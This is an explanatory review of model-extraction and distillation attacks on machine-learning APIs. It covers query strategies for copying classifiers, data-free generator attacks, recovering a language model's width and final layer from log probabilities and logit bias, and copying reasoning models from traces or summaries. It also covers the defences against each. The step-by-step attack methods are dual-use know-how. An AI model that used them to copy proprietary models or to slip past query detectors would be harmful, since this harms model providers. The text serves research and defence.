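- **Uncertainty** picks the photographs for which the substitute's probabilities have the highest entropy.
- **K-center** picks photographs whose predicted probabilities differ most from those of photographs already queried.
- **DFAL** calculates the smallest alteration that would change the substitute's label for each photograph, and picks the photographs that need the least. The attacker sends the originals, not the altered versions.
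- **DFAL + K-center** makes a shortlist with DFAL and then uses K-center to pick a varied set from it.

Suppose the substitute gives one photograph probabilities of (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and another (0.02, 0.03, 0.95). The uncertainty rule selects the first. But if the attacker has already queried hundreds of photographs with probabilities near (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), querying another may improve the substitute little, and K-center would select the second.

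Pal and colleagues also copied text classifiers with sentences from Wikipedia, using only the first two rules. The table shows fidelity on the target's own test data, first for random choice and then for whichever rule did best. The Fashion-MNIST results come from the 2019 version of the work. The attacker received only labels and knew the target's architecture.

| Target's task | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries | 30,000 queries |
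| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 91.6% / 95.8% | 95.9% / 97.7% | 97.4% / 98.2% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 62.4% / 73.5% | 69.3% / 83.2% | 71.6% / 83.4% |
| Traffic signs | 67.7% / 72.7% | 79.5% / 84.3% | 83.8% / 86.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.8% / 64.2% | 71.4% / 73.5% | 76.8% / 78.4% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 76.5% / 77.2% | 79.5% / 82.0% | 82.4% / 84.0% |
| Whole film reviews (IMDB) | 71.7% / 77.7% | 74.7% / 81.8% | 79.2% / 82.9% |
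| News topics | 74.5% / 75.9% | 82.8% / 84.2% | 84.2% / 87.0% |

On Fashion-MNIST, 10,000 well-chosen queries gave a better copy than 30,000 random ones. For traffic signs, 20,000 chosen queries were about as good as 30,000 random ones. On CIFAR-10, choosing queries carefully added at most about two points.

These gains are somewhat overstated because they use the best rule for each case, which an attacker wouldn't know in advance. With 10,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the combined rule reached 61.5%, which is worse than choosing queries at random. The results are also noisy. The combined rule's fidelity on Fashion-MNIST fell from 83.2% to 80.8% when the budget rose from 20,000 to 25,000 queries, so differences of two points may be due to chance.

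The 2019 version reports that its method improved fidelity on image tasks by an average factor of 4.70 over random noise. Randomly chosen photographs would give a factor of about 4.47, according to the paper's figures for 30,000 queries. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from using real photographs rather than from choosing among them. The attacker's collection also has to be varied. When Pal and colleagues used CIFAR-10 images instead of ImageNet photographs, the copies were consistently worse.

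On two of the harder tasks, seeing probabilities helped the attacker more than choosing queries well. With 10,000 queries and the best rule for choosing them, probabilities raised fidelity from 64.2% to 77.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.7% to 86.9% on traffic signs. Both results are close to what the attacker got with 30,000 queries and labels alone.

*Knockoff Nets* has an adaptive method that uses ImageNet's hierarchy of categories to choose the next query. Pal and colleagues consider this a limitation because it requires images that are already annotated. Their own rules work on unannotated images, such as those an attacker might gather from the web.

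### Generating every query

An attacker with no real data can train a second network, called a generator, to invent queries. The version by Truong and colleagues repeats the following steps:

1. The generator turns random numbers into a batch of images.
2. The attacker measures how much the target and the substitute disagree about these images, by adding up the differences between their logits.
3. The attacker adjusts the generator so that its images cause more disagreement.
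4. The generator makes five new batches, and the attacker trains the substitute on them to reduce the disagreement.

The images only have to expose differences between the two models, so they don't have to look like anything recognizable. As the substitute improves, the generator has to find new differences.

Step 3 is difficult because the attacker needs to know how the disagreement would change with each pixel. The attacker can calculate the substitute's part from its weights, but the target's weights are secret. The attacker therefore moves the image *x* a tiny distance ε in a random direction *u*, queries the target again, and estimates the slope of the disagreement *D*:

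slope along *u* ≈ [*D*(*x* + ε*u*) − *D*(*x*)] / ε

Truong and colleagues used a step of ε = 0.001. If that step raises the disagreement from 1.500 to 1.502, the slope is 2, and the attacker adjusts the generator so that its images move in the direction of *u*. If the disagreement falls, the attacker moves them the other way. The attacker has the generator's weights, so ordinary training can turn the desired change in the image into a change in those weights.

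Testing one random direction reveals little about how to change an image with 3,072 numbers, but it shows which way along that direction increases the attacker's objective, and this was enough for the attack to work. When the team randomly reversed the estimate half the time, the CIFAR-10 copy never got above 20% accuracy. Averaging over ten directions gives a better estimate but takes 11 queries per image instead of two. The copy then needed 20 million queries to reach 85% accuracy, compared with 10 million with a single direction.

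| Target | Target's accuracy | Queries | Copy's accuracy | Recovery ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers | 96.2% | 2 million | 95.2% | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 20 million | 88.1% | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 30 million | 89.9% | 0.94 |

Twenty million queries is 400 times the number of images in CIFAR-10's training set, and would have cost about $2,000 at Amazon's old price. Jagielski and colleagues' semi-supervised copy of a similar CIFAR-10 classifier reached 87.98% accuracy with only 250 queries, because their attacker had the training images without the labels. An attacker can make up for a lack of similar data with more queries, but needs far more of them. Here the difference was a factor of 80,000, though the two teams' methods also differ in other ways.

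The 20 million figure also excludes the queries an attacker would use to find settings that work. Truong and colleagues say accuracy can be sensitive to these settings. When they tried to reproduce MAZE, a similar attack by Kariyappa and colleagues, their CIFAR-10 copy reached only 45.6% accuracy, well below the published result.

An attacker without real data has no test images either, so can't easily tell how good the copy is. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) points out that the copy's accuracy can rise and fall during the attack as the generator's images change, and the attacker doesn't know when to stop. The paper's method trains the generator so that its images change less abruptly.

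Truong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could save queries by first training a mediocre substitute on unrelated real pictures and then using a generator to improve it. This should help because a new substitute has random weights and gives the generator little guidance about which images are useful.

### Why the generator needs probabilities

The slope estimate works only if the target's output changes when the image changes slightly. Suppose a small step raises the probability of "cat" from 0.7000 to 0.7004. The label is "cat" both times, so an attacker who sees only labels would see no change. Rounding probabilities to two decimals would also hide the change, so it might be a better defence against this attack than against copying with real photographs.

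Truong and colleagues compare logits, which the attacker has to recover from the probabilities. In the example near the start, the logits 5, 3 and 0 gave probabilities of 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −0.13, −2.13 and −5.13. They are spaced the same way as the logits, but all three are lower by the same amount, which the attacker can't work out from the probabilities. The attacker subtracts their average, −2.47, from each and gets 2.33, 0.33 and −2.67.

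These are the original logits shifted so that they average zero. The logits of the three networks the team checked already averaged almost exactly zero, so for those networks the recovered values are close to the originals. Without this correction, the CIFAR-10 copy's accuracy was 73.2% instead of 88.1%.

Comparing the probabilities directly with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, gave 76.7%. The slope of this measure shrinks as the substitute gets closer to the target, so the generator has little to learn from.

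An attacker who sees only labels has to train the generator without estimating the target's slopes. Sanyal and colleagues (2022) use the substitute's slopes instead. The attacker can calculate these exactly without querying the target, but they are useful only to the extent that the substitute already resembles the target. The method also trains the generator to produce images that the substitute assigns to many different classes, which addresses the problem of a target that classifies most noise as "frog". Oliynyk and colleagues list the method in their review as a data-free attack that uses only labels.

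### Random words against BERT

Random queries can work much better with text. Krishna and colleagues (2020) copied classifiers and question-answering models built on BERT, a language model pre-trained on a large amount of text, by sending them nonsensical, random sequences of words. They adapted the sequences to each task, for example by building a question partly from words in the passage it referred to.

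Pre-training helps explain why this worked. The attacker's substitute also started from a publicly available pre-trained model, so it already represented the meanings of words and much of the grammar. The attacker needed the queries only to learn what the owner had added by fine-tuning. Random words are also more familiar to a language model than random pixels are to an image classifier, because the language model has seen each word many times.

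The substitutes in Pal and colleagues' text experiments lacked this advantage. They were small networks that had to learn the meanings of words from the queries alone. After 100,000 queries made of random words, fidelity was 75.8% for sentences from film reviews, 53.2% for whole reviews and 35.5% for news topics. The review classifiers have only two classes, so 53.2% is barely better than guessing. Using all 89,000 Wikipedia sentences instead gave between 86% and 90% on the three tasks. The targets were also simpler than BERT, so comparing these results with Krishna and colleagues' can't isolate the effect of pre-training.

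### Detecting unusual queries

An attacker without similar data often sends queries that look different from those of ordinary customers, and a provider can watch for this. PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues proposed in 2019, measures the distance from each new query to the nearest earlier one with the same label. For ordinary customers, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Jacobian-based augmentation makes them deviate from it because it creates every new picture from an earlier one. In the MetaMind attack, each of the 784 pixel values changed by at most 0.1, so a new picture was at most 0.1 · √784 = 2.8 from its original.

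In Pal and colleagues' tests, PRADA detected Papernot and colleagues' attack after 210 queries on MNIST, 380 on CIFAR-10 and 710 on traffic signs. It did not detect Pal and colleagues' own attack even after 30,000 queries, because separate natural photographs lack the pattern of distances that PRADA detects. PRADA should easily detect data-free extraction, since estimating slopes requires pairs of almost identical images. An attacker could try to avoid detection by sending the two images in each pair from different accounts.

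Another approach is to check whether each query belongs to the target's task. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* describes a filter made from a pre-trained ResNet-101 with a new final layer. The team trained that layer to distinguish the owner's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs, then tested the filter on the owner's test images and 10,000 other ImageNet photographs.

| Target's task | Attacker's queries caught | Honest queries wrongly flagged |
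| --- | --- | --- |
| Retina scans | 99% | 1% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 4% |
| Bird species | 93% | 7% |
| Caltech-256 | 63% | 44% |

The filter failed on Caltech-256 because that dataset's photographs of everyday objects and animals look much like those in ImageNet. Two of three existing detectors caught more of the attacker's queries there, 87% and 88%, but only at a setting that also flagged 44% of honest ones. When set to flag only 5% of honest queries, the three detectors caught at most 13% of the attacker's. On all five tasks, the new filter did about as well against photographs from OpenImages, which it had not trained on, as against those from ImageNet, so it had not just learned the quirks of ImageNet.

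The filter takes little compute to train and checks each query separately, so spreading an attack over many accounts doesn't help. But when attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the filter flags only a small share of honest queries. If 100 of every 10,000 queries to the bird classifier came from an attacker, the filter would flag 93 of those and 693 honest ones, so almost nine in ten alarms would be false. Real customers may also send more unusual pictures than the test images in this experiment, which would add to the false alarms.

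Attackers with in-distribution data can evade both kinds of detection because their queries look like an honest customer's. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* argues that no detector of unfamiliar inputs can catch such attackers. The provider could still limit the number of queries or charge for a large block of them in advance. According to the paper, these measures would slow attackers down but not stop them. They would also make the service less useful to honest customers.

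## What do token probabilities reveal about a language model?

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, its layers turn the text so far into a hidden vector of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's width. The final layer multiplies this vector by a matrix *W* to get one logit for each of the *V* tokens in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The width *d* is usually much smaller than *V*. LLaMA 65B, for example, has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

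Each set of logits is a weighted sum of the *d* columns of *W*, where the weights are the entries of the hidden vector. The logits can therefore vary in only *d* independent ways, whatever the prompt.

Suppose a tiny model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, and the rows of *W* are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). An attacker sends three prompts:

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Logits |
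| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 3) | (1, 3, 4, −2) |
| 3 | (3, 2) | (3, 2, 5, 1) |

For all four tokens, the third set of logits is 1.4 times the first plus 0.2 times the second, which would be unlikely if the logits could vary freely. The logits from any further prompt would also be a combination of the first two sets. The rank of the logits, meaning the largest number of sets where none is a combination of the others, is therefore 2, which is the model's width.

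*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six open models whose widths are public. Because of rounding errors, real logits are never exact combinations of one another, so the team used singular value decomposition, which measures how much the logits vary in each independent direction. They looked for the point where the variation suddenly drops to the level of rounding error. For a model with a width of 2,048, the drop appears only after slightly more than 2,048 prompts. The estimate was exact or off by one for five of the six models. For GPT-2 Small it was 757 instead of 768, because that model hardly uses the other 11 dimensions.

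### Recovering the final layer

The same logits reveal *W* itself, up to an unknown *d* × *d* matrix. If *G* is any invertible matrix of that size, then

*W* · *h* = (*W* · *G*) · (*G*⁻¹ · *h*)

In the example, let *G* have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The rows of *W* · *G* are (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 0), and the first hidden vector changes from (2, 1) to (1, 1). The logits are still (2, 1, 3, 1), so an attacker who sees only logits can't tell which pair of matrix and hidden vector the model uses.

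For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, *W* contains about 410 million numbers and *G* about 17 million. By this count, only 4% of the layer remains undetermined, although the attacker doesn't know any of the original weights. Carlini and colleagues show that the normalisation in most transformers rules out many choices of *G* and roughly halves the number of unknowns, but they have no efficient way to use this.

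### Getting the logits from an API

The team knew of no commercial API that returned all the logits. According to OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), its API returned the logarithms of the probabilities for up to five of the most likely tokens at each step. These log probabilities differ from one another by the same amounts as the corresponding logits.

Customers could also set a logit bias, a number that the service adds to the logits of chosen tokens to make them more or less likely. An attacker can use it to bring any token into the top five.

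Suppose the tiny model's logits are (2, 1, 3, 1) and the API returns only the top two tokens, which are the third and the first. The attacker adds a bias of 10 to the second token, raising its logit from 1 to 11. The API now returns the second and third tokens, whose log probabilities differ by 8. Subtracting the bias gives −2, so the second token's original logit is 2 lower than the third's.

With five tokens per answer, the attacker keeps one as a reference and learns four new logits per query. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries for each prompt. Finding only the width takes far fewer queries, because logits for slightly more than *d* tokens are enough to determine the rank.

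The attack also works with less detailed outputs. Suppose the API returns only the top token's log probability, and the attacker lowers by 1 the logit of another token that has probability 0.2. Before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, that token's weight falls to 0.2/*e*, or 0.074, and the total falls to 0.874. Rescaling then raises the top token's probability by a factor of 1/0.874, or 1.14, and the attacker can calculate the 0.2 from this rise. If the API returns no probabilities, the attacker can increase a token's bias until the model picks it, which reveals how far that token's logit was below the top one.

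Carlini and colleagues compared how well these methods recover logits:

| Output | Correct binary digits | Queries per logit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log probabilities of the top five tokens | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Log probability of the top token, with a bias of only 0 or −1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| The chosen token alone | 18.0 | 3.7 |

An attacker who sees only the chosen token needs about 15 times as many queries as one who sees five log probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar increase, of 20 to 100 times, when extracting small classifiers from labels.

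### The attacks on OpenAI's models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five models that were available on 1 January 2024. OpenAI confirmed that the widths they recovered for all five were correct but asked them not to publish two of them. The team recovered the final layer of only the two oldest models and estimated the cost of doing so for the others.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
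| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

After the team chose the best *G*, the typical error in the recovered weights was 0.0007 or less. In their tests on open models, random weights had an error of about 0.02.

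Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently developed nearly the same attack at the same time. They estimated that it would cost under $1,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. They used nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities to estimate the model's width at between 4,600 and 4,650, then guessed that the true figure was 4,096 because developers usually choose powers of two. An overestimate is plausible because faulty outputs can only increase the apparent width, but the guess relies on convention as well as measurement.

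The width helps an attacker estimate the model's size. Finlayson and colleagues inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo uses around 7 billion weights for each token, like most known transformers with a width of 4,096. The post *Inferring the model dimension of API protected LLMs* gives a rough formula for the number of weights, 10 · layers · width². For Llama 2 7B, with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, this gives 5.4 billion. The attacker still has to guess the number of layers. A mixture-of-experts model could also have many more weights in total than it uses for each token.

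Log probabilities can also show an attacker other parts of the architecture that the provider keeps secret, such as the type of normalisation. LayerNorm, a common type, subtracts the average from each hidden vector, which removes one dimension. RMSNorm, an alternative, doesn't. Carlini and colleagues checked for the missing dimension and found that ada and babbage use LayerNorm.

Knowing this structure also lets an attacker collect detailed outputs with fewer queries. In the tiny example, an attacker who has the first two sets of logits needs only the first two numbers of the third set, 3 and 2, to work out the factors 1.4 and 0.2 and then the remaining logits, 5 and 1. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this reduces the number of queries needed for a full set of probabilities from 20,000 to 800. The attacker must first collect about 4,096 full sets, but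 can then gather training targets for a copy much faster.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses the same shortcut to recover a hidden prompt. For a model of width *d*, it replaces the whole distribution at each step with the log probabilities of *d* fixed tokens.

### Identifying a model from its probabilities

Two models with the same width almost never produce logits in the same *d*-dimensional space, so the space can serve as a signature. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on versions of Pythia-70M saved at different points in its training. A full set of logits from one version fitted only that version's space, and not the spaces of the versions saved just before and after it. This method can identify a model from one full set of probabilities without the prompt, whereas LLMmap, described earlier, uses several text answers.

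Customers could use the signature to check what a provider is serving. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but the space doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only some earlier layers. If the space changes as well, the final layer has changed. The signature could also expose a company that sells an open model in breach of its licence, though the company could avoid a match by fine-tuning the model slightly.

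Anyone who has extracted the space can forge the signature by inventing logits that fit it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) proposes a stricter test. Many models scale their hidden vectors to a fixed length before the final layer, which places them on a sphere. Multiplying by *W* stretches the sphere into an ellipse with many dimensions, and the logits must lie on it. Extracting this ellipse takes on the order of *d*³ log *d* queries, so forgery is difficult but not impossible. The test also requires log probabilities, which the paper describes as hard to obtain by late 2025.

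### What the APIs return in 2026

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected providers in December 2023. According to the team's web page, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google introduced defences after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited customers' use of log probabilities and logit bias together in one query. This makes the attack more expensive but does not rule it out. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

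By 2026, access depends on the model as well as the provider:

- **OpenAI.** Its API reference, *Create chat completion*, still lists both log probabilities and logit bias, but warns that support differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models. A developer in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message that rejects log probabilities for reasoning models. Another customer, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports getting them from those two models with reasoning switched off.
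- **Google.** Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log probabilities for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform, for the chosen token and its top alternatives. A customer in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash returns them but the two newer models don't.
- **Anthropic.** *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide for customers who use OpenAI's software with Claude, lists log probabilities and logit bias among the settings that the API ignores.

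Both the official pages and the forum posts indicate that an attacker can't count on getting token probabilities from the newest models. However, forum posts are weak evidence of a company's policy, and settings can change without notice.

### Attacks that need less

In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume an API that returns only the log probability of the token the model picks and doesn't let users set a logit bias. They consider this typical of commercial services, although Anthropic offers less and some OpenAI and Google models return more.

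In this attack, the attacker learns a token's log probability only when the model outputs that token. The attacker therefore uses strange prompts, made from groups of characters such as emoji, Braille and Arabic, for which no next token is much more likely than the rest. After sampling each prompt many times, the attacker keeps the tokens that appeared under all the selected prompts and estimates the rank of the matrix of their log probabilities.

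Restricting the API made the attack less accurate and far more expensive, but didn't stop it. On 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average, though it was exact for four models and within 10% for twelve. For models with billions of weights, the attack needed more than 200 billion tokens. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost more than $200,000 for an approximate width, whereas Carlini and colleagues paid $200 for the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

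Response times are much easier to collect. A model with more layers takes longer to produce its first token. Ellis and colleagues used this delay, together with the model's width, to estimate the number of layers and weights. The average error was about 53% for models with more than 3 billion weights when the width was accurate. The estimates are too imprecise to reproduce the design, but they can distinguish a small model from one ten times its size.

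Letting users add a bias to a token's logit can leak information about the logits even if the service returns no probabilities. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) recover the overall level of the logits, which even exact probabilities don't reveal. Computers store large numbers less finely than small ones, so the rounding when a service adds a bias depends on the size of the original logit. This rounding can change which of two tokens the model chooses. By observing the choice, an attacker can determine a pair of logits exactly in at most 52 queries, if the service uses standard 32-bit arithmetic and the attacker knows the range in which the logits lie.

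Chen and Gong tested this on 11 public models. In a separate experiment, they recovered a small model's whole final layer, up to the usual unknown matrix, from chosen tokens alone. A provider can hide the overall level of the logits by subtracting the largest logit from all of them before adding the bias, but the differences between logits remain visible and are enough to find the width.

### What stays hidden

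None of these attacks recovers the weights of earlier layers, because the attacks rely on the final layer being linear and the earlier layers are not. Methods that exactly recover small ReLU networks don't help either, since they need inputs that can change by tiny amounts. In LLaMA 7B, the final layer contains about 131 million of the roughly 7 billion weights, or 2%. This layer is of little use without the rest, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it.

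Some researchers are looking for structure beyond the final layer. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) combines many beginnings of a text with many continuations and arranges the resulting logits in a large table, which is also close to low-rank. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) studies how to use this property to learn a model. Such a method would imitate the model's behaviour on whole texts without recovering its weights. These results are still far from a copy of a commercial model, because the pattern is approximate and the guarantee is theoretical.

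Even a short list of token probabilities can give someone training a copy most of the model's probability distribution. If the top five tokens have a combined probability of 0.97, only 0.03 is left for all other tokens. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) uses this remainder as a measure of what the attacker doesn't know. The remainder is large when the model has many reasonable ways to continue, so returning only the top five tokens hides the least when the model is most confident.

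### What customers lose

In its announcement, Google recommends log probabilities for classification, autocomplete and evaluating systems that answer from retrieved documents. The customer who posted about GPT-5.1 and 5.2 wanted them to measure confidence in classification labels.

Customers can estimate a missing probability by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often each answer appears. With 100 samples, the estimate is typically off by up to 5 percentage points, and the customer pays for 100 answers instead of one.

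Removing logit bias would stop customers from using it to block unwanted words and to force answers into a fixed format. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of these uses and still prevent their attack. They also describe disguising the model's width by adding small random components to the final layer. In their demonstration, GPT-2 Small appeared to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768, with little effect on its predictions.

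Finlayson and colleagues favor keeping the probabilities available. They argue that knowing the model's width helps a competitor little, while customers can use the probabilities to check whether a provider has changed its model. Their argument is weaker for a provider worried about distillation, because the probabilities also serve as detailed training targets for a copy.

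## What do a language model's answers and reasoning reveal to a copier?

Most people who copy a language model today send it prompts, store the responses, and fine-tune a student model to produce the same text. They don't use token probabilities, so each token of a response serves as a hard label.

Many text responses together reveal how likely the target was to pick each token. Suppose the target continues a sentence with "so" 70% of the time and "thus" 30% of the time. Training on its responses gives the student's weights the same push, on average, as training on the probabilities (0.7, 0.3). *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) proves this for any target that picks tokens in proportion to its probabilities. A single response gives only a noisy sample of that average, so the copier needs more responses than it would if it saw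 the probabilities.

### Answers, summaries and traces

A reasoning model can produce three kinds of text for one question. Here they are for "How many different orders can the letters of BANANA take?"

| Output | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Final answer | 60 |
| Reasoning summary | Count the orders of six letters, then correct for the repeated As and Ns. |
| Reasoning trace | Six letters have 720 orders. Three As look alike, so divide by 3. No, three As have 6 orders among themselves, so 720 / 6 = 120. The two Ns halve that to 60. Check with ABA: 6 / 2 = 3 orders, namely AAB, ABA and BAA. Correct. |

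With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a one-token answer carries at most 16.6 bits, while a 1,000-token reasoning trace could in principle carry 16,600. The trace can also include a mistake, its correction and a check, which a student model can't learn if it is trained only on the final answer, such as "60".

GPT, Claude and Gemini models hide their full reasoning traces and return a summary with the answer. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, counts copying that targets reasoning traces among the most urgent kinds. If traces are much more useful to a copier than summaries, hiding the traces should protect a model well.

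### What reinforcement learning changes

After distillation, a copier can keep training the student with reinforcement learning. The student tries each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This needs no teacher, but the student learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

Distillation can help a student model get its first successes. A student that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 0.8% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. If distillation raises its success rate to one in 20, that chance rises to 34%.

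Javaheri and colleagues measured how much this helps on three sets of maths problems. A Llama model with 3 billion weights averaged 19.8% after distillation, 24.3% after reinforcement learning and 30.5% after both. A small Gemma model showed a similar gain, from 14.7% with reinforcement learning alone to 21.5% with both. For three small Qwen models, distillation added at most 1.3 points to what reinforcement learning achieved alone.

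They then compared full traces with summaries. The teacher was an open Qwen model with 14 billion weights, so the team had its full reasoning on about 8,000 questions. Another model summarised each trace, keeping the key results but not the derivations. A small Llama model turned the summaries back into worked solutions, and the student trained on those. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and the other two tests contain harder competition problems.

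| Student's training | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning only | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Full traces | 33.4% | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| Rebuilt traces | 24.0% | 10.3% | 10.4% |
| Full traces, then reinforcement learning | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Rebuilt traces, then reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| Full traces, second round of both | 48.4% | 26.1% | 22.4% |
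| Rebuilt traces, second round of both | 49.0% | 23.5% | 20.6% |

Before reinforcement learning, the student trained on full traces did clearly better on all three tests. After one round of reinforcement learning, the two students were about equal on the competition problems, and both beat the student that had no teacher.

On GSM8K, however, the student trained on rebuilt traces stayed 12 points behind the one trained on full traces, and did worse than it would have with no teacher. Javaheri and colleagues attribute this to training questions that covered easy problems poorly, and they focus on the harder tests because a copier would care most about those. A second round on harder questions closed the gap on GSM8K but opened a gap of about two points on the competition problems. That gap is small, but it may mean full traces have some lasting value.

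The summaries did contribute something, because when the small Llama model wrote solutions without them, the student gained nothing on the harder problems after reinforcement learning. Training directly on the summaries didn't help after reinforcement learning either.

### The same test on commercial models

Javaheri and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, using the reasoning summaries and answers that any customer receives. They also had full reasoning traces for the first two. According to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*, researchers recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in the summer of 2026, and the companies then fixed the flaw, but not everywhere by the time Javaheri and colleagues ran their tests.

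After reinforcement learning, students trained on full traces averaged 28.8% (GPT-5 mini) and 29.1% (Claude) over the three tests. Students trained on traces rebuilt from summaries performed similarly. On GSM8K, students trained on rebuilt traces were again somewhat less accurate than those trained on full traces for GPT-5 mini and Gemini, but more accurate for Claude.

These averages are slightly below the 30.5% from the Qwen teacher, a far weaker model that anyone can download. This student gained nothing from copying a commercial model rather than a free one. It may have been too small to benefit from the better teachers, or the questions may have been too easy to show their advantage.

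The traces were also short. Half of Claude's had 175 tokens or fewer, so a summary could not leave out much. If a problem takes a model 20,000 tokens of trial and error, a summary of a few hundred tokens would omit nearly all of that work, and a small model might not be able to fill in what is missing.

The result also comes from only one student model. With Qwen students, it made no difference after reinforcement learning whether the copier had used full traces, rebuilt traces or no teacher. The Gemma and Falcon students the team tried were too weak for the experiment. The result is evidence that summaries can be enough for a small model learning school and competition maths, but it is weaker evidence about a company training a very large model.

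### OpenAI's study of November 2026

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal study comparing the same kinds of output on tasks closer to what worries developers. Every training run started from the same pretrained student. In the baseline, the student learned from what users normally see: final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions (the model's exchanges with other software). Other students had access to the teacher's exact reasoning traces.

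OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the teacher's work consisted of programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, and it describes the results without giving scores. After supervised fine-tuning, the students trained on exact traces usually did better. After further reinforcement learning, they did better only at the largest inference budget tested, meaning the most computation a student could spend on a task, while the students trained on visible outputs did better at smaller budgets. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* is less precise, reporting that the advantage persisted at "higher inference budgets".

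OpenAI nevertheless takes the results as a sign that protecting traces can limit the spread of cyberattack skills. OpenAI ran the study itself, and the study supports a policy the company already follows. In the tests after reinforcement learning, hiding the traces would not have hindered the copier at most budgets.

The largest budget may still matter most, because someone who wants a model for difficult attacks would presumably let it reason for as long as possible. A student model that has learned to explore, backtrack and check may need to generate a lot of text before those habits improve its answers.

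This could reconcile the two studies, because Javaheri and colleagues allowed their students at most 2,048 tokens per response and so could not have seen an advantage that appears only with long reasoning. Both studies found that full traces are better after fine-tuning and that reinforcement learning removes much of the difference. It is not yet known whether a large student with a large token budget would keep an advantage on maths.

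### Can a provider show its reasoning and still protect it?

A summary also hides intermediate steps that honest customers might want to check. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes a compromise called PART, in which a small model removes the self-talk from a trace ("No, wait, three As have 6 orders") and reorders the partial conclusions. A person can still follow the argument, but the paper reports that student models of different sizes consistently learned less from the rewritten traces.

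PART suggests that a reasoning trace's form matters as well as its facts. But Javaheri and colleagues observe that all earlier work they know of on distillation attacks tested student models right after distillation. A defence that looks strong at that stage may do little against a copier who continues training with reinforcement learning.

They checked this for antidistillation sampling, which steers the teacher towards wordings that make a student worse. This steering also makes the teacher's own answers worse. The table gives average accuracy over the three maths tests.

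| Traces | Qwen student, distilled | Qwen student, then reinforcement learning | Llama student, distilled | Llama student, then reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Unaltered | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Altered, teacher 10% worse | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Altered, teacher 30% worse | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |

The Llama student is a better test of the defence than the Qwen student. Unaltered traces added 3.6 points to Llama's score but only 0.3 to Qwen's, which left little benefit for the defence to remove. Llama scored two to three points lower with altered traces than with no traces, even after reinforcement learning. The paper's main text, however, presents the Qwen results and concludes that reinforcement learning defeated the defence.

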